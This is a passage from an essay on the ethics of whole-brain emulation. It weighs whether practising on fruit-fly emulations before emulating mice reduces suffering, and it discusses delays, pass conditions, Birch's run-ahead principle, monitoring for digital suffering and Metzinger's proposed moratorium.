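The acceleration argument counts every later mouse run as a harm, which many people would dispute. Some of those runs might replace experiments on live mice. Under the earlier illustrative chances of feeling, a live mouse that suffers as badly as one in a faulty run counts for 20 units. If each of the 10,000 later runs causes one unit of harm and one run in 20 spares a live mouse, the runs spare 500 mice and prevent 10,000 units of harm, as much as they cause. If the experiments they replace are only a tenth as bad, half of the runs would have to spare a mouse to prevent as much harm as they cause.

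The same reasoning applies to flies. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen thought Eon's fly might feel pleasure and pain, but added that replacing billions of laboratory flies would be a large gain for animal welfare. After reading Eon's technical account, Braathen became much less confident that the company had copied a fly's brain at all.

Patients might also benefit if emulated mice help researchers develop treatments faster, and an emulated mouse in good conditions might have a life worth living. Andregg says that Eon wants to give its fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". Anyone who counts these benefits may welcome faster work on mice. But cheap emulations could lead laboratories to do more experiments while using as many live mice as before, and then the later runs would be almost entirely additional harm. So the acceleration argument depends on what laboratories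 do with a mouse emulation, which nobody can yet predict.

### What a delay is worth

The third claim is true if nobody does anything useful during the delay. If laboratories carry out the same 10,000 runs five years later, with the same faults and rules, the emulated mice suffer just as much.

A delay may even make things worse. If the method arrived soon, only well-funded groups could at first afford the memory to run a mouse model, and a regulator could find them. If it arrives ten years later, when that much memory is cheap, thousands of people might run a mouse as casually as programmers now run the fly in Doom.

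A delay helps if people use it to prepare. If a year of work on pain markers, stopping rules and protective laws made each later run 1% less harmful, that year would save 100 units. This is more than all the practice on flies saves during development, and the work need not involve an emulation. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, is already writing an ethics framework for brain emulation, in part because ethical questions about AI often received attention only after companies had released their systems. The framework covers researchers' responsibilities, consent and fair access for patients. Work on rules for emulated animals would also need to start early.

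A delay is also more useful if its length isn't fixed in advance. A team that will move to mice on a set date has little reason to fix the last difficult faults in its fly emulation. If the team can move on only after the emulation meets agreed conditions, the length of the delay depends on how well the practice goes.

### Conditions for moving from flies to mice

A pass condition is a test that the emulation of one species must pass before work on the next species may start. Nobody has adopted pass conditions for the step from fly to mouse. The conditions in the table are reconstructed from faults that researchers have already found. The last column compares them with Eon's fly, because Eon is the clearest case of a company that wants to take this step.

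| Condition | How researchers could check it | Eon's fly in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts experiments it hasn't seen | Fix the model, then activate or silence neurons in live flies | Shiu and colleagues did this for the brain model, without the body |
| The real wiring produces the behaviour | Replace it with scrambled wiring, and with a worm's | No comparison in Eon's technical account |
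| The link from brain to body rests on measurements | Record descending neurons while flies move | Team set it by hand |
| Lessons carry over to mammals | Use rules learned in flies to predict recordings from mouse tissue | No such test in Eon's technical account |
| Runs stop when they go wrong | Cause runaway firing and silence on purpose, and time the response | No such test in Eon's technical account |

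The fourth condition matters most for the welfare argument because it is the only one that directly tests whether fixes carry over. A fly emulation could meet the other four and still teach modellers nothing that holds for a mouse.

The conditions would protect mice only if somebody set them in advance. Suppose a flawed fly emulation has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team tries ten such versions with independent chances of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Examiners could limit the number of attempts or use fresh recordings each time. They would also have to decide beforehand what happens after a failure, or the team might explain it away.

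Eon is drafting its own framework for describing the fidelity of emulations and has invited outside comments. A company shouldn't set the standard that decides whether it may carry out its business plan, even if it means well. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* instead calls for a scientific discussion of success criteria and validation measures for each goal.

It also matters who applies the conditions. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man a child who would have a decent life, but with an implant that gives the man complete control over the child's mind. If everyone in his world reliably did what justice requires, the offer would be harmless. If everyone enjoyed cruelty, accepting it would be wrong, and no institution could help, because cruel people would run it. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks that whether anyone may create emulations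 depends largely on the rules that restrain their makers.

He favours several competing institutions over a single central authority, which would make it harder for one captured regulator to approve every mouse project. But a laboratory that could choose its own examiner would probably choose the most lenient, so several institutions would work better if any one of them could stop a project.

Conditions about fidelity make an emulated mouse less likely to be in pain because of a fault, but more likely to be able to feel at all, so it could still suffer from how it is used. Before researchers move from flies to mice, there should also be conditions on use, such as a maximum length for runs, a ban on experiments that would be too painful for a live mouse, and a named person with the power to stop a run.

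### Birch's run-ahead principle

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed the run-ahead principle in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. He argues that regulation of potentially sentient AI should be stricter than current technology alone would justify, because it should also account for where the technology could credibly go. Laws take years to write, and a sentient system might appear before they are finished. Birch treats brain emulation as one way this could happen.

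For emulation, the principle would require rules for mice while researchers are still working on flies. If lawmakers started in October 2026 and took three years, the rules would take effect in late 2029, after Eon's target of March 2028 but before E11 Bio's five-year plan could deliver a mouse connectome. Birch also wants a licensing scheme, with a mandatory code of practice, for organisations whose work creates even a small risk of sentient AI. He thinks panels of ordinary citizens should judge which precautions are proportionate. A licence would be a natural place for pass conditions.

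The principle leaves open how strict the rules should be. People will disagree about which plans are credible, and the makers have a reason to tell investors that their plans are credible and regulators that they are far off. If regulators take every announcement seriously, they may stop harmless work on flies. But it is easy to write rules for mice before anyone has a reason to break them, and laboratories will probably resist less before they have spent $100 million on a connectome.

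### Saad and Bradley on monitoring

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley's 2022 paper *Digital Suffering* proposes a strategy called "access, monitor, prevent". The strategy is to create advanced digital minds only if we have a way of knowing what they experience, then monitor their functional states, which are defined by the role they play in the system, and keep the minds out of any that indicate suffering.

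A thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers could help us infer what an emulation experiences. Suppose surgeons gave you a silicon copy of part of your brain that does what the original does, with a switch between the two. If the copy produced different experiences, your experience would change each time somebody flicked the switch. But you would notice nothing, since everything that controls your beliefs and reports would work as before. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the copy must produce the same experiences. If he's right, and we understand a brain's experiences, we also understand those of any system that works the same way.

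Saad and Bradley think this gives a moral reason to prefer emulation to other ways of building digital minds, since an emulation copies a brain that people can already study. To follow their strategy when moving from flies to mice, modellers would have to show that the mouse emulation works like a mouse's brain in the relevant respects. They would also need a list of the states that accompany suffering in live mice, and software that stops the emulation when one appears. They could use flies to develop the software but would have to take the list from mice, which would mean more experiments on live animals.

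The strategy works best for accurate emulations, which need it least. A faulty run differs from the mouse's brain, so the argument from identical function doesn't apply to it, and a monitor that looks for a healthy mouse's pain signals might miss a pain that no healthy mouse has. This makes practice on flies more valuable, because each fault that researchers fix beforehand brings the first mouse runs closer to the accuracy at which monitoring works. People who think that experience depends on the chemistry of neurons will reject the thought experiment, because they don't accept that a silicon copy would feel anything.

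### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He presents the ban as a starting point that further research could justify loosening, lifting early or extending. Chomanski contrasts this outright ban with the more modest measures that the philosopher John Basl has suggested for reducing the risk.

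The moratorium would rule out a mouse emulation, because anyone who ran one without being sure that software can't feel would knowingly risk creating consciousness. It might also rule out a faithful fly emulation. If so, researchers would reach 2050 with better connectomes but little experience of what goes wrong when they run them. They could still measure synapses, study tissue from mice and work on theories of consciousness. A moratorium that exempted flies would give them more than 20 years to practise, which would fit well with a plan to emulate simpler animals first.

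A ban also has to reach the people most likely to break it. Suppose it stopped 70% of the 10,000 later mouse runs and the least careful groups carried out the rest. The total harm would still fall unless each remaining run became more than three times as bad. That is possible, because groups working in secret would be unlikely to share their repairs or let anyone inspect their runs. Even so, a ban that most laboratories obeyed would probably prevent far more harm than practice on flies does in the harm model.

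### Never emulating a mammal

Researchers could also decide never to emulate a whole mammalian brain. If the first claim is right and later use is nearly all harm, it supports this choice, which would prevent all 10,200 units of harm in the example. Going straight to mice without practising on flies would avoid only the 5 units from the fly runs. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against emulating mice than against practising first.

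Giving up whole-brain emulation of mammals would mean losing whatever good mouse emulations might have done, including sparing any live mice they would have replaced. Researchers could still get some of that benefit by modelling pieces of mammalian cortex. They could also continue emulating flies, but only for the sake of the science and of live flies, as there would be no mammalian emulations for the practice to protect.

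The decision would have to cover people as well as mice. Some researchers mainly want to emulate human brains, and if they could not test their methods on a mouse, the first complete mammalian brain anyone tried to run might be a human volunteer's. Unlike a mouse, a volunteer could consent beforehand, and the emulation might be able to say that it was in pain. But the faults in balance, dendrites and learning that are specific to mammals would then first appear in an emulated person.
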